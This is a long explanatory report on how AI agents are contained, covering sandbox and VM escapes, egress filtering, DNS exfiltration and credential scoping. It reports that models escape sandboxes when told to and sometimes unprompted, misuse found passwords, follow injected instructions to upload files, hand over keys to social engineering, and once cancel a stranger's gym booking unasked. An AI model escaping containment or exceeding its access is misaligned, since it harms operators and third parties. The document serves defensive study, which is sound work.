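Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) describes a harder test, in which a researcher at the security company gave OpenAI's GPT 5.6-Cyber one instruction, to break out of an ordinary virtual machine on a Linux computer and read a file on the host. By the researcher's count, the agent escaped three times.

In the first attempt, the agent used a flaw that had become public a few weeks earlier. The attack crashed the host after about an hour, and the researcher counted it as an escape, assuming that a little more work would have made it succeed. After the researcher updated the host's kernel, the agent escaped by combining two flaws that developers had already fixed, but the fixes had not reached the host's older version of Linux. Finally, the researcher installed the newest virtual machine software with only the necessary features.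 The agent escaped again after roughly 12 hours, using four flaws, three of them previously unknown.

The test involved one computer, one model and an explicit order to escape. The researcher also started the agent on the host and gave it remote access to the virtual machine, because escape attempts were likely to crash the virtual machine. The researcher accepted that this created some risk of cheating. The last escape used four flaws, one of which already had a fix that was missing from the host's kernel. A fully up-to-date system would have blocked that route, though the agent might have found another.

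The same agent failed to escape from Firecracker, but it crashed the host, which on a shared server would have interrupted other customers' work. Trail of Bits thinks the agent might have escaped with more time and recommends limiting how long agents run, giving them a fresh environment for each use, and restricting their network access and credentials.

An agent may also escape a virtual machine without any flaw in the hypervisor. In July 2026, SC Media UK's *AI agent escapes VM sandbox via Linux zero-day vulnerability* reported that researchers at Accomplish AI had used a flaw in the Linux kernel to get Claude Cowork out of its virtual machine on a Mac. Once out, it could reach login keys and cloud credentials. macOS doesn't use the Linux kernel, so the flaw must have been in the virtual machine's own kernel. Accomplish AI's advice to restrict folder access suggests that the escape also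 relied on folders shared with the Mac. The Linux developers had fixed the flaw in mid-June. Anthropic has reportedly moved Cowork to its cloud by default, but people who still run it locally remain exposed.

In May, Anthropic had concluded that standard components such as hypervisors and gVisor held up in its products, while the parts it had built itself failed. The later tests are consistent with that record but make it less reassuring. The standard components have a good reputation mostly because they resisted human attackers, who are expensive and get tired. A model can study the same code for 12 hours at a time, on as many machines as the attacker's budget allows.

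Anthropic has reported mixed results on whether sandboxes contain its models. The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* describes an early version of the model that was told to escape a secured sandbox and did, gaining broad internet access from a system that should have reached only a few services. An outside tester later saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a sandbox flaw to read files outside its environment, which Anthropic rated as low severity. However, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that a search of recent internal evaluations found no case of a model breaking out of the company's standard sandbox to reach outside resources. The search did find several configuration mistakes that models had used, and Anthropic has moved its riskiest cybersecurity tests to stronger isolation.

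### Trusted programs outside the sandbox

A sandbox can work as designed and still fail to protect the host. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) presented seven weaknesses that the company Pillar Security had found in four coding tools: Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In most cases, the agent could get around the sandbox without breaking it, by writing a file that a trusted program outside would later use.

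Four of the seven weaknesses came from the way code editors treat project files. When a developer opens a project, the editor may look for the right version of a programming language, check the history of changes and run preset tasks. It follows instructions in the project's files to do this, on the old assumption that a person wrote those files and others reviewed them. The agent has permission to write in the same folder, so a hijacked agent can leave a file there that the editor later runs outside the sandbox, with the developer's full access.

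The other three had different causes. Antigravity's Mac sandbox allowed everything that wasn't on a list of forbidden actions, an approach that Saltzer and Schroeder warned against in 1975, and the list had gaps. Codex judged from a command's name that it only read files and approved it, although some of the command's options let it do more. Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI let the agent reach a service that manages containers. The service runs outside the sandbox with high privileges, so it could do things that the agent could not.

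The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents' sandboxes without ever breaking them* reported that three vendors had patched their products. Google accepted the two Antigravity reports as valid but downgraded them because it judged the attacks hard to carry out. Pillar sells a product that monitors this kind of handoff between agents and other programs, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. The weaknesses were still real, since vendors fixed five of them and Pillar received a bounty for a high-severity bug in Codex. Cohen and colleagues do not show how often attackers use such methods.

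A stronger sandbox would not solve the problem on its own. If an agent works inside a virtual machine but shares the project folder with the host, the editor on the host can still run the file the agent wrote. NVIDIA recommends two other measures. The first is to stop the agent from changing any configuration file that controls agent software, even inside the project and even with the user's approval, so that a person has to edit such files by hand. The second is to run the whole editor and everything it starts inside the sandbox. The first measure is inconvenient for developers who want an agent to configure their tools. The second leaves fewer trusted programs outside the sandbox that could run the agent's files, but it also puts more of the developer's working environment within a hijacked agent's reach.

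### How often models try to get out

Most of these tests told the agent to escape or assumed that an attacker had hijacked it. Anthropic's tests in weakened sandboxes measure how often a model leaves when given only an ordinary task. *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 used material from outside its sandbox 39% of the time in one evaluation of more than 1,800 scenarios. The rate was 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 (released in November 2026), 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 5.1% for Sonnet 5.5.

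Siren, the test that O'Rahilly and Kaviani described the same month, examines in more detail what models do once they find a way out. It uses 26 flawed sandboxes, including containers and virtual machines. Each scenario gives the model a routine software task and places something useful, such as a password or a file, just outside the sandbox. The instructions never say that the model may leave, although some mention deadlines or the consequences of failure. The newest models reached outside in up to a third of scenarios. They used what they found in a way that no reasonable reading of the task allowed in only 0.6 to 1.6% of scenarios, compared with 25.8% for Mythos 5 and 12.7% for Mythos 5.1.

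An agent that looks outside its sandbox and finds a password without using it has done little harm, but it has still crossed a boundary that its operator was relying on. If the material outside contains an injected instruction, just reading it could be enough to get the agent hijacked.

The wording of the instructions had a large effect on how often models reached outside. Faisal reports that removing text that gave the model broad authority over its machine, or that told it to search thoroughly, cut the rate by 23 to 26 percentage points in five of the six models tested. Removing deadlines and warnings about failure changed the rate by at most 6 points. In Irregular's wiki experiment, instructions to work around obstacles may also have made reaching outside more likely.

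Explaining the sandbox to the model helped even more. The most effective single measure was an explanation that named the type of sandbox and listed six rules, including one to stop and report when the task required something the model had not been given. Giving the model a tool for reporting weaknesses also helped, since it provided an alternative to exploiting the weakness or abandoning the task. With these two measures combined with auto mode, models reached outside the sandbox in at most 3.7% of scenarios, and five of the six models never misused what they found.

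Faisal concludes that clear rules do more than any technical barrier. That may be true of a model that is trying to cooperate, but an attacker who hijacks an agent can tell it to ignore the rules, and a misaligned agent may choose to ignore them. According to 杨 (2026) in *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, Anthropic cautions that the measures do not replace correct configuration and patching, and that the rates do not predict how often escapes happen in real use. Anthropic has not fully established why its newer models behave better, so it is hard to know whether the improvement will carry over to the next ones.

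Models are getting better at finding the software flaws needed to escape a sandbox. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published software vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. Mythos 5.2 leaves its sandbox far less often than Mythos 5 did, but someone who hijacked it would control a more capable model inside the sandbox.

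## How are an agent's network access and credentials limited?

A hijacked agent can do harm without escaping its sandbox if it can send the files it reads to a stranger or log in to another service with a password it has found. Tuttle (2026) makes this argument in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, written for Vercel, a cloud company that offers sandboxes for running code. Even if the sandbox is a virtual machine that works perfectly, the code inside it can also scan a company's internal network or attack somebody else's website.

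Cutting the sandbox off from every network would prevent all of this, but few agents could then do their jobs. A coding agent has to fetch its project and the libraries the project uses, and an office assistant has to reach the user's mail. Operators therefore try to permit only the connections a task requires and to give the agent as few credentials as possible.

### Checking traffic on its way out

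Egress control blocks all of an agent's outbound connections except those to destinations on an allowlist written by the operator. An agent that fixes bugs in a company's billing software might need to reach only the company's code server and a registry of shared libraries. An allowlist like this would have blocked the theft of cloud credentials in Anthropic's phishing exercise.

The list can also change during a task. Tuttle describes a sandbox that can reach a library registry while trusted setup code runs, but loses that access before the agent's own code starts. It then briefly gains access to the destination for the results, and finishes with no outgoing connections. If the agent encounters a malicious instruction halfway through, it has fewer places to send data.

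The next step is to force all outgoing traffic through a proxy, a program that relays or blocks it. Some proxies only handle traffic from programs that follow a configuration setting, which hijacked code can ignore. Vercel runs its firewall on the host, outside the virtual machine, and the host redirects outgoing connections to it regardless of how the software inside the virtual machine is configured. Even code that has taken full control of the virtual machine can't switch the firewall off.

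The proxy can then check each connection's destination. Most web traffic is encrypted, but an encrypted connection normally begins with an unencrypted message that names the site. Vercel's firewall compares this name with the allowlist before it connects to anything, and compares the IP address with a separate list of permitted and forbidden ranges. An operator can use the second list to keep an agent away from the company's internal machines. Once a connection passes both checks, the firewall forwards the encrypted traffic without decrypting it. This keeps the traffic private, but it also means the firewall can't check what the traffic contains.

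To check whose account a request uses, or what the request would do, the proxy has to decrypt it. Vercel does this only for sites that the operator selects. The firewall impersonates the site, using a certificate (a digital document that certifies a server's identity) that the sandbox is configured to accept. It reads the request and then opens a second encrypted connection to the real site. This lets it allow an agent to submit results to a service but not to read other customers' records there. It can also send the request to the operator's own program, which might remove personal data, scan a downloaded library for malware or keep a record for auditors.

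NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* gives some evidence that strict egress limits slow attackers down. Over six months, the company's red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, assessed a range of agents. Where strict egress limits were in place, the testers could not open a direct connection to the agent's machine. They had to work entirely by chatting with the agent, which was slower and less reliable, and restart the session whenever it began to refuse. NVIDIA doesn't report how many agents it tested or how often each attack worked, so these findings rest on the testers' judgment.

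The testers still got several agents to print passwords and keys in their replies. The operator has to leave this route open, and the Copilot attack also used it. Keeping the secrets out of the agents' reach would have helped in NVIDIA's cases, but egress limits would not have, because the attacker was the person reading the replies.

### The Claude Cowork case

Claude Cowork's virtual machine can contact only destinations on an allowlist. The list includes Anthropic's API, the interface through which other programs use the company's services, because Cowork can't function without it. Anthropic says its most consequential containment failure involved this approved address.

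An outside party showed Anthropic how to steal files through this address. A malicious document in the folder the user had shared with Cowork contained hidden instructions and the attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and used the attacker's key to upload them through the API's file-storage function. The egress proxy allowed the traffic because it was going to Anthropic, and the files arrived in the attacker's Anthropic account.

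The other limits worked as intended. Claude did not break out of the virtual machine, and it could take files only from the shared folder. The user's main credentials stayed on the host, but this did not prevent the upload, because the attacker had supplied a different key. Anthropic's statement that its defenses inside the model had nothing anomalous to catch seems too strong, since a model that ignored the document's hidden instructions would not have uploaded anything. But the upload was an ordinary request to an approved service, so checking network traffic by destination would not have revealed a problem.

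Anthropic fixed the flaw by checking each request's credentials as well as its destination. Each Cowork virtual machine gets its own token for the session. A new proxy intercepts traffic to Anthropic's API and passes only requests that carry this token, so it rejects a request with an attacker's key. It also blocks requests that would make Anthropic's servers fetch content from another address.

The new proxy runs inside the virtual machine because, according to Anthropic, its servers can't tell a request from Cowork apart from any other customer's request. The servers would accept another customer's key because it is valid. Only the virtual machine can establish that the request came from inside Cowork. However, an agent with full control of the virtual machine could presumably tamper with the proxy. Vercel's design avoids that problem by running the firewall on the host.

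Anthropic now thinks of each allowlist entry as a grant of capability, rather than just a place Claude can contact, because the agent can use every function it can reach at that address. Approving the API so that Cowork could consult the model also allowed file uploads to any Anthropic account. Many other entries also allow more than their intended use. For example, a code-hosting site approved so that an agent can download libraries also lets anyone with an account publish text. To allow only downloads, the operator has to restrict the kind of request or the account, and both checks require decrypting the traffic.

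### Indirect routes and the confinement problem

An approved service may also connect to other systems. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) warns that an agent that takes over an allowlisted destination can reach whatever that destination can reach. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents reached the internet from a closed test environment by taking over the one service they were allowed to contact, a proxy for downloading software packages.

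An agent doesn't always need to take over a service to reach outside sites. Nearly every agent has to contact a language model, and some model providers offer web search or page retrieval as part of the same service. CoSAI (2026), an industry coalition on AI security, describes tests of nine leading models in a hardened sandbox that permitted only the connection to the model. Some of the models still reached outside sites by having the model provider fetch pages for them. CoSAI advises operators to treat this connection as a possible way out like any other, for example by routing model requests to servers they control.

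This problem is much older than agents. In 1973 the computer scientist Butler Lampson described the confinement problem. A customer on a shared computer wants to run somebody else's program on private data, for example to work out taxes, without the program passing the data to the program's owner. Lampson listed ways the program might leak the data. It could save a copy in a file or send a message to another program. If it sends its owner a bill for each use, it could hide information in the bill. It could also vary how hard it works the machine, so that another program could measure the changes in speed and read them as a code. Lampson called this last route a covert channel, meaning one that nobody intended for communication.

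The simplest solution is total isolation, in which the confined program may not call any other program. Lampson recognized that this is usually impractical and proposed instead that if a confined program calls another, the customer must either trust the second program or confine it under the same rule. For an agent, this means the operator must either trust or restrict every service on the allowlist. GitLab similarly advises that a package proxy should be able to contact only the registries it serves, and should refuse administrative requests that ordinary downloads never make. Operators should also defend any internal service that untrusted code can reach as if that service were exposed to the open internet.

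A flaw in Vercel's sandbox shows how hard the rule is to follow. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reports research that the security startup AIR published in October. AIR's researchers made a digital certificate that code in the sandbox could send to an approved server. When the approved server processed the certificate, it contacted a second server that the researchers controlled and sent the data with the request. The destination check did not block the transfer because the sandbox never connected to the second server.

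Niv Hoffman, AIR's co-founder, said Vercel had asked for time because it was not yet clear how to fix the flaw. AIR had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in an attack but could not rule it out. Limiting the approved server's outgoing connections would have stopped the data at the second step. However, an operator who approves another company's server usually cannot control what that server contacts.

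The most common channel of this sort is probably the domain name system, or DNS. Before a computer can contact a website, it has to look up the site's numeric address. The request passes from one name server to another until it reaches a server run by whoever owns the name. A program can therefore put stolen data into the name it looks up, and the owner of the name can read the data from the request and send instructions back in the reply. The program never connects directly to the attacker's machine. Like the bill in Lampson's example, a name lookup is a legitimate message with room for extra information.

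BeyondTrust (2026), a security company, found this channel open in AgentCore, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) product for running agents. AgentCore's Code Interpreter runs the code that agents write, and AWS had advertised its sandbox mode as providing "complete isolation with no external access". When BeyondTrust's researchers asked the sandbox to contact a test address, the connection failed, but the lookup reached their server. They went on to control a program inside the sandbox and used it to copy out made-up customer records and keys from storage that the interpreter's account could read.

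BeyondTrust reported the channel in September 2025. AWS introduced a fix in November, withdrew it the same month, and decided in December to correct the product's documentation instead. AWS explained that the sandbox needs name lookups to use Amazon's storage service. AWS closed the channel in April 2026, a month after BeyondTrust published its findings.

In the meantime, BeyondTrust had advised customers with sensitive data to switch to a private network that they configure themselves. That works only if they also filter DNS lookups. *DNS Exfiltration From an Air-Gapped VPC* (Mikhalev, 2026) describes a private AWS network with no route to the internet and no public addresses. Machines inside it could still look up outside names until Mikhalev added a DNS firewall. Vercel's firewall applies the operator's domain rules to lookups as well as to connections, which should stop this kind of leak.

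CoSAI recommends testing before every run that the sandbox blocks what it should. The test is easy for name lookups, and BeyondTrust found the open channel in a single attempt. Lampson's subtler covert channels are much harder to test for, because the tester has to think of them first. If an operator can't close a channel, capping how much data leaves can still limit the loss.

### Three places to keep a key

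Network limits control where an agent can send requests, and credentials determine what those requests can do. Programs typically log in with an API key, a long string of characters that works like a password. Most keys work for anyone who has a copy, from any computer, until someone cancels them.

It is easiest to put the key inside the sandbox, in a file or an environment variable (a named value that the operating system passes to running programs). NVIDIA notes that security guides often recommend environment variables because the key is then never written to disk. That advice is reasonable when only the owner's code runs there, but an agent that can run commands can print all of these variables. NVIDIA's testers also found keys in project folders, command histories and the places where command-line tools store their logins.

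The testers often obtained keys by what NVIDIA calls frog-boiling. They gave the agent tasks that looked legitimate but were bound to produce errors, then worked with it to find the causes. Eventually they pretended to discover that the errors were related to the secrets, which the agent then revealed. Sometimes the testers just said that they were administrators or were debugging the system.

A second arrangement keeps the key on the host. The agent sends its request without a key, or with a placeholder, and the proxy adds the real key before forwarding it. In Vercel's version, the firewall adds the key only to requests to the destination the operator has chosen, and the operator can further limit it to one type of request. NVIDIA's testers could not have gotten a key from an agent set up this way, because the agent would not have had one. A hijacked agent can still misuse the key while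 the sandbox is running. For example, if the key permits deleting records, the agent can send a request to delete them and the proxy will add the key.

The third arrangement is a short-lived token, which a separate service issues for one task or session. NVIDIA recommends limiting each token to what the task requires and revoking it as soon as the task is complete. Anyone who steals such a token gets less access for less time. Cowork's session token works this way, and an administrator can cancel it without logging the user out.

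| | What a thief could take away | What a hijacked agent could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Key inside the sandbox | The key, which works anywhere until someone cancels it | Anything the key allows |
| Key added by a proxy | Nothing, if the proxy sends the key only to the right place | Anything the key and the proxy's rules allow, while the sandbox runs |
| Short-lived token | A token with little access, which soon expires | Anything the token allows, until it expires or someone revokes it |

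Docker Sandboxes failed to meet the condition in the table's second row. It runs coding agents in virtual machines, and Docker promises that real keys never enter those machines. According to The Hacker News' *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious AI Agent Kit Updates Steal Developers' API Keys* (2026), a proxy on the host replaces the placeholder with the real key. A package called a kit contains an agent's configuration, including the destinations that should receive each key. The first time a kit requests a key, the developer sees the destinations and approves or declines them.

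Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998*, by Peyton Kennedy, reports that the software recorded the approved destinations but never consulted the record. When a request arrived, the software checked only that some approval existed for the service, then sent the key wherever the kit's current version specified. A developer could therefore approve a harmless kit, and a later version could send the key to an attacker without requiring new approval. Kennedy confirmed this with a dummy key and a test server. The log showed an ordinary permitted connection and didn't mention a key.

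Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to be suspicious of remembered checks applies closely here. The flaw arrived with a new consent system in September 2026, and Docker fixed it on November 30. Nobody had reported an attack that used it. According to The Hacker News, every sandbox on the machine shared the keys stored in the usual way, so one malicious kit could have taken a key that several agents used. Giving each sandbox its own short-lived token would have limited any theft to one agent's work, and only until the token expired.

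### Whose authority does the agent use?

Protecting an agent's credentials from theft doesn't prevent the agent from using them for the wrong person. The most common failure NVIDIA's red team found was that agents didn't check who was talking to them. Several agents held one employee's credentials but answered any authorized user of the internal network. For example, an assistant with a finance manager's login might tell an intern what everyone earns. The testers could misuse an agent's credentials through the agent, and could often also extract them and use them elsewhere.

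These agents were confused deputies, like the compiler at Tymshare. An egress allowlist would not have stopped the misuse, since the requests came from inside the company and went to services the agent was supposed to use. NVIDIA recommends instead that the agent respond only to named users, and that its permissions for each request match those of the person making it. The first control would have blocked the intern, while the second would have let the intern use the assistant but see only what interns may see. NVIDIA's testers found that agents that ignored unauthorized users were much harder to attack.

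To apply the second control, the software has to treat the agent and its user as different parties. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes five parties to an agent's action: the user, the organization that runs the agent, the main agent, any sub-agents it starts, and the tool that carries out the action. Their rights can differ, since a user may ask for something the organization prohibits, and the organization may offer a tool that some users are not entitled to use. A valid login establishes who is making a request, but not whether this agent may take this action for this user as part of this task.

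Many agents use the user's login. This is convenient and prevents the agent from doing anything the user could not do. But it also gives the agent all of the user's access, including what the task doesn't need, and makes the agent's actions hard to distinguish from the user's in other services' records. An agent with its own identity can have fewer rights than the user, and an administrator can shut it off separately. However, it may also have rights that some of its users lack, and so become a confused deputy, a program that misuses its rights on behalf of someone who doesn't have them. Anthropic is still considering which approach to take across its products and expects that it may combine the two.

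Agents also delegate to other agents. A lead agent may divide a job among several sub-agents. CoSAI's rule is that a sub-agent's authority must be equal to or narrower than that of the agent that started it:

sub-agent's rights ⊆ lead agent's rights ⊆ rights the user delegated

Permissions can be narrowed each time a task is delegated. Suppose a manager who can edit all of a department's files asks for a report on one project. The lead agent needs to read that project's folder and write one new file. A sub-agent that summarizes two contracts needs to read only those two. If one contract contains a hidden instruction to delete the folder, the sub-agent can't comply because it has no right to delete anything. If every sub-agent inherited the manager's login, the same instruction could destroy the department's files.

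CoSAI applies the rule to the actions and conditions in a grant as well as to the files or accounts it covers. If another system can't represent the narrower grant, the request should fail. This could be inconvenient, because many older services offer only full access or none. The rule also doesn't limit the combined effect of many permitted actions, a problem that Surapani and colleagues consider largely unsolved. For example, a sub-agent allowed to look up one customer at a time could copy the whole customer list with enough lookups.

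Narrow delegation works only if the service at the end of the chain enforces it. CoSAI cites a case, reported by ABC Australia in August 2026, in which an agent built on Claude was booking a gym class. The gym's booking system did not check whether customers were canceling their own reservations. The agent discovered this and canceled a stranger's place without being asked. It had legitimate access to the booking system, so no sandbox or list of allowed destinations would have stopped it. A check on who held the reservation, either in the gym's system or in a rule on the individual tool call, would have prevented the cancellation.

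### An agent's cloud credentials

Cloud services are a test case for short-lived tokens because they already use them widely. Amazon's AgentCore lets a customer attach an execution role to an agent's code, and the role determines which Amazon services the code may use. BeyondTrust explains that AgentCore puts temporary credentials for this role in the small virtual machine where the code runs. Any code running there can potentially read them.

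In September 2026 BeyondTrust described two flaws that would let an outsider do this. AWS provides a helper program that installs software libraries in the Code Interpreter's sandbox. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* that a specially written library name could make the helper run an attacker's command. The name might come from a user, a web page the agent had read or a list in an untrusted project. AWS fixed the helper, but the researcher Sergio Garcia found a way around the fix. According to Smith (2026) in *A Package Name Was All It Took*, AWS made a second, more thorough fix in July.

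The attack did not break the virtual machine's isolation. It also required an outsider to influence the library name and the customer to be running a vulnerable version with a role attached to the interpreter. Without a role, the attacker could have run commands in the sandbox but would have found no Amazon credentials there. BeyondTrust therefore recommends attaching no role when the code doesn't need one. AWS (2026) tells customers who can't update not to pass untrusted or model-generated names to the helper.

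When there was a role, its permissions determined how much damage an attacker could do. BeyondTrust's earlier research had found that the default role in AWS's starter kit for AgentCore could read every storage bucket in the customer's account, use every database of one type and open every stored secret. The credentials were temporary, but a few minutes may be long enough to copy a list of passwords. Operators therefore need narrow permissions to limit what a thief can do with stolen credentials, as well as short lifetimes to limit how long the thief can use them. BeyondTrust also warned that an attacker's actions under the role could look like the application's normal activity in AWS's logs, so the theft might go unnoticed.

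A broad role can also connect agents that should be separate. *AgentCorruption* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports on an attack that the security company Zenity published in October. Anyone who could chat with one publicly available AgentCore agent could obtain its cloud credentials with a single message. Those credentials gave access to every AgentCore agent in the same account and region, including their source code, private conversations, memories and stored keys. A company's public help desk agent could therefore have exposed the agent that handles its contracts.

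AWS doesn't regard this as a vulnerability. It had made the first step harder in February, and Zenity says AWS reduced the default role's permissions sometime between June and the end of September. A role limited to the agent's own data would have confined the attack to the agent the attacker was already talking to. Separate accounts for unrelated agents would also have limited the attack, since the stolen credentials worked only within one account.

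KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* reports that AWS previewed identities for individual agents in December 2026. Separate identities should make it easier to give each agent its own permissions and to trace what it did. But someone still has to narrow those permissions to what each agent needs, and the broad default role in AWS's starter kit suggests that this step is tempting to skip.

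## How can permissions be fitted to each task?

The minimum access an agent needs changes with each request. An agent that works as an office assistant may summarize mail for one request and pay an invoice for the next, so permissions that cover everything it might do give it far more access than any one task needs.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses an email-sending tool to illustrate the problem. The assistant needs the tool if the user asks it to email Alice an update. If the user asks for a summary of unread messages, the tool mostly benefits an attacker who has hidden instructions in one of them. The right limit may also depend on something the agent learns partway through the task, such as which chat account belongs to the user.

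OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid login doesn't establish which actions an agent may take. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar criticism of OAuth, a standard that websites commonly use when a user lets one program act on an account with another company. A bank that uses OAuth can check whether the agent may make transfers, but not whether the user wanted to send $100 to Bob. Splitting the permission more finely doesn't help much, because there are too many combinations of amount and recipient to list, and some amounts are unknown until the agent looks something up, as when the user asks to pay a quarter of a credit card balance.

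### Do agents choose the weaker tool by themselves?

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent can be given every tool and trusted to pick the least powerful one that will do the job. The test used 544 simulated scenarios in eight fields, including healthcare, databases and computer infrastructure. Each gave the agent a task and six tools, three with low privilege and three with high privilege. For example, to answer a question about an appointment, an agent might read only the calendar or search a whole workspace that also contains mail and files.

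Every tool could complete the task on its own, so the agent never needed a high-privilege one. Yang and colleagues confirmed this with two other models and then human reviewers. They also made low-privilege tools return temporary errors, such as a failed connection. The agent had up to five turns to try again, switch tools or stop. The researchers counted a failure whenever the agent used a high-privilege tool while a suitable low-privilege one remained untried.

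Six of the eleven models failed in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and below 10% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. Errors made the problem much worse. GPT-5.2 chose a high-privilege tool immediately in only 5 scenarios, but chose one in 13 after trying one low-privilege tool and in 35 after trying two. Most models were most likely to choose tools that used administrator rights or skipped a safety check.

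General safety training did not reliably reduce unnecessary use of high-privilege tools. After one method taught Qwen2.5-7B to refuse harmful requests, the model's score on a test of harmful behavior fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of unnecessary high-privilege tool use rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Telling models in the prompt to prefer low privilege and to retry before escalating reduced such use, but the effect weakened once tools started to fail.

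Training models specifically for this choice worked better. Yang and colleagues first trained models on examples of careful tool selection, then used reinforcement learning to reward them for completing tasks with low-privilege tools. Qwen3-8B's rate fell to 27.0%, and a smaller Qwen model that reasons before acting reached 18.9%. Both models performed nearly as well on general tests as they had before the training.

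The scenarios were simulations, and newer models may choose better. But none of the agents broke a rule, because their operators had made all six tools available. An operator who wants the agent to use the calendar tool can get that result more reliably by not offering the workspace search.

### Five levels of restriction

Surapani and colleagues argue that a system should authorize each action separately instead of trusting the agent broadly from the start. An operator can narrow an agent's access at five levels. The table applies them to an office assistant asked to summarize messages about a conference.

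| Level | A narrow setting for the conference summary |
|---|---|
| Tools the model can see | Mail search, mail reading and file writing, with no calendar or payments |
| Calls the harness allows | Any number of searches, but only one new file |
| Arguments of each call | Only messages from the organizers, and only one destination folder |
| Data the tool returns | The text of matching messages, without attachments |
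| Authority passed to sub-agents | A sub-agent that summarizes one message gets no tools |

Hiding tools is the simplest of these methods. *Parallax* (2026) describes a system in which the agent starts with a single tool for loading others and loads only the groups its current task requires. If it loads none because it only needs to summarize a text, an injected instruction can't make it misuse those tools during that turn. A hijacked agent could presumably load more tools on its next turn, so something outside the agent still has to check how it uses them.

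Restricting a tool's arguments is more precise than allowing or blocking the whole tool. *The Stochastic Deputy* (2026) describes a test in which an agent works for one hotel but its database also holds other hotels' records. One version of the database tool has no argument for naming a hotel, so the agent cannot request another hotel's records. The researchers tried to get the agent to request them anyway, using a plausible excuse from the user, a fake system command and an instruction hidden in a guest's note. They recorded attempts separately from leaks to distinguish an agent that declines to try from a tool that makes the attempt impossible.

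*Bounded Agents* (2026) tests limits on the authority that agents pass to each other. It simulates an attacker who already controls the model completely by inserting the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate one. If an attack then fails, the model's resistance to injection can't be the reason.

Not all developers use these controls. Of the 35 developers in *The Perils of Agency* (2026), 9 described controlling which data and tools their agents could reach, and 8 described limiting the tools or how agents could use them. Some also restricted which tools agents could combine, to keep sensitive data out of unsuitable services.

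### Removing one ingredient of a theft

The combination of tools matters because two tools that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, writes that an attacker can easily steal data from an agent that has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft.

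Suppose a user asks the office assistant to summarize the day's unread mail. One message, based on an example of Willison's, tells the assistant to forward the user's password-reset emails to an outside address and then delete them. If the assistant obeys, the attacker can probably take over several of the user's other accounts.

The operator could remove the private data by giving the assistant a separate mailbox for public inquiries, which would contain no password resets. The operator could remove the untrusted content by showing the assistant only messages from colleagues. Or the operator could let the assistant read everything but stop it from sending mail, loading images or web pages, and showing links. The assistant might still try to obey the stranger's message, but it would have no way to send the emails out.

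It could still delete them, though, because the trifecta covers only theft. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) also covers deletion. Under this rule, an agent may do no more than two of three things in a session: process untrustworthy input, access sensitive systems or private data, and change things or communicate externally. The limit applies at least until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection. Deleting mail is a change, so an assistant that reads strangers' messages in a private mailbox may not delete or send mail.

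An agent with only two of the rule's properties can still do harm, though Meta's diagram labels every pair "safe". For example, an agent that reads strangers' web pages and posts to a company's public account may have no private data, but an instruction hidden in a page could make it post something defamatory.

Both rules are easy to apply but make agents much less useful. Meta gives the example of an email assistant that needs all three properties because it reads new messages, looks through old ones for context and sends replies. Agents can also acquire all three by accident because, as Willison notes, people connect tools from different suppliers, none of whom can control the combination. A single connector for the code-hosting site GitHub had all three by itself, since it could read strangers' bug reports, open private projects and publish changes.

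More elaborate designs make a similar trade-off. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Willison (2025) discusses a paper by researchers from IBM, ETH Zurich, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere. The patterns in that paper make agents more secure by preventing them from solving arbitrary tasks. The systems in the rest of this section are designed to keep the agent general by setting different limits for each task.

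### Progent: rules that change during the task

Progent checks an agent's tool calls against a policy before they run. The policy is a list of rules, each allowing or forbidding calls to one tool when the arguments meet certain conditions. A rule might let the agent read mail only if it requests exactly 20 messages. Progent applies "forbid" rules before "allow" rules and blocks any call that matches no rule. It normally returns an error explaining the refusal, so the agent can try another way to complete the user's task.

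Writing such rules by hand for every request would be impractical, so a language model drafts them. It sees the user's request and the list of tools, but nothing yet that an attacker could have written. As the agent works, the model proposes changes to the rules. An ordinary program called an SMT solver, which can settle certain questions of logic exactly, then compares the new policy with the old one. If A(P) is the set of all tool calls that policy P allows, a change from P to P′ is a narrowing when

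A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

meaning that the new policy allows nothing that the old one did not. Progent applies narrowings automatically. Any other change is an expansion and needs approval, from a person or from a rule that the operator has set in advance.

Shi and colleagues follow one attack through the system. The user asks the agent to carry out the instructions in an email titled "TODOs for the week". The first policy allows the agent only to search for that email.

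| The agent's call | What comes back | What happens to the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the email | A request to summarize recent mail and post the summary to the user's Slack, a workplace chat service | An expansion to allow reading mail, looking up the Slack account and posting, which needs approval |
| Look up the Slack account | The user's account name | A narrowing to allow posts only to that account, which is automatic |
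| Read 20 recent emails | The emails, one of which contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider | No change, or a proposed expansion that the approver can refuse |
| Send the inbox to the outsider | An error, because no rule allows sending email | No change |
| Post the summary to Slack | Confirmation | No change |

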